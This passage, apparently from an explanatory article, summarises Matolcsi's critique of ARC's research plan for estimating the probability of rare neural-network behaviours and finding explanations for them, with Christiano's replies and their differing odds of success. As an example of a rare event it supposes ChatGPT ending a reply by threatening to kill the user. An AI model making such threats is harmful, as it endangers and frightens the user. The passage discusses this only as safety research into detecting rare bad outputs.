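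Matolcsi also doubted that some probabilities could be estimated at all. One example was the probability that ChatGPT, given a prompt of ten random dictionary words, writes at least 100 words and ends by threatening to kill the user. So many different texts could end that way that Matolcsi saw no hope of adding up their probabilities. If the model can search the web, the probability also depends on what it finds there.

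ARC usually responded that such estimates do not have to be precise, but only have to reflect what the model itself has learned about the probability. Matolcsi could not find a clear meaning for this standard after a year at ARC. The matching sampling principle is a clearer standard, but an estimate of zero already meets it for events this rare. Matolcsi's example is therefore a problem only for ARC's further hope of doing far better than sampling.

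An ARC researcher conceded most of Matolcsi's point about inputs known only through examples. Any realistic model learns from real data, so a useful method will eventually have to deal with such data. The researcher still preferred to work on precisely specified problems first, because the later difficulties should be easier to define once explanations exist. The 2026 reply was more optimistic and proposed learning the simplest facts about the data that are enough to derive the model's performance, then explaining everything else by deduction. ARC has not tested this proposal on a neural network.

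The main disagreement is about how hard it is to find explanations. Christiano thinks it very likely that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, but gives less than even odds that finding one is not much harder than finding the phenomenon. His main evidence is the history of mathematics, in which people have eventually explained most of the patterns they discovered. Matolcsi offers the Hadamard conjecture as a counterexample. It states that for every multiple of four, there is a square matrix of that size with entries 1 and −1 and perpendicular rows. Most mathematicians believe the conjecture, but ARC's researchers could not find a simple argument for why it should be true.

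Matolcsi put the chance that ARC's full plan will work at about zero. Christiano puts it at about 10%, and thinks that if the plan is going to fail, there is a significant probability ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months.
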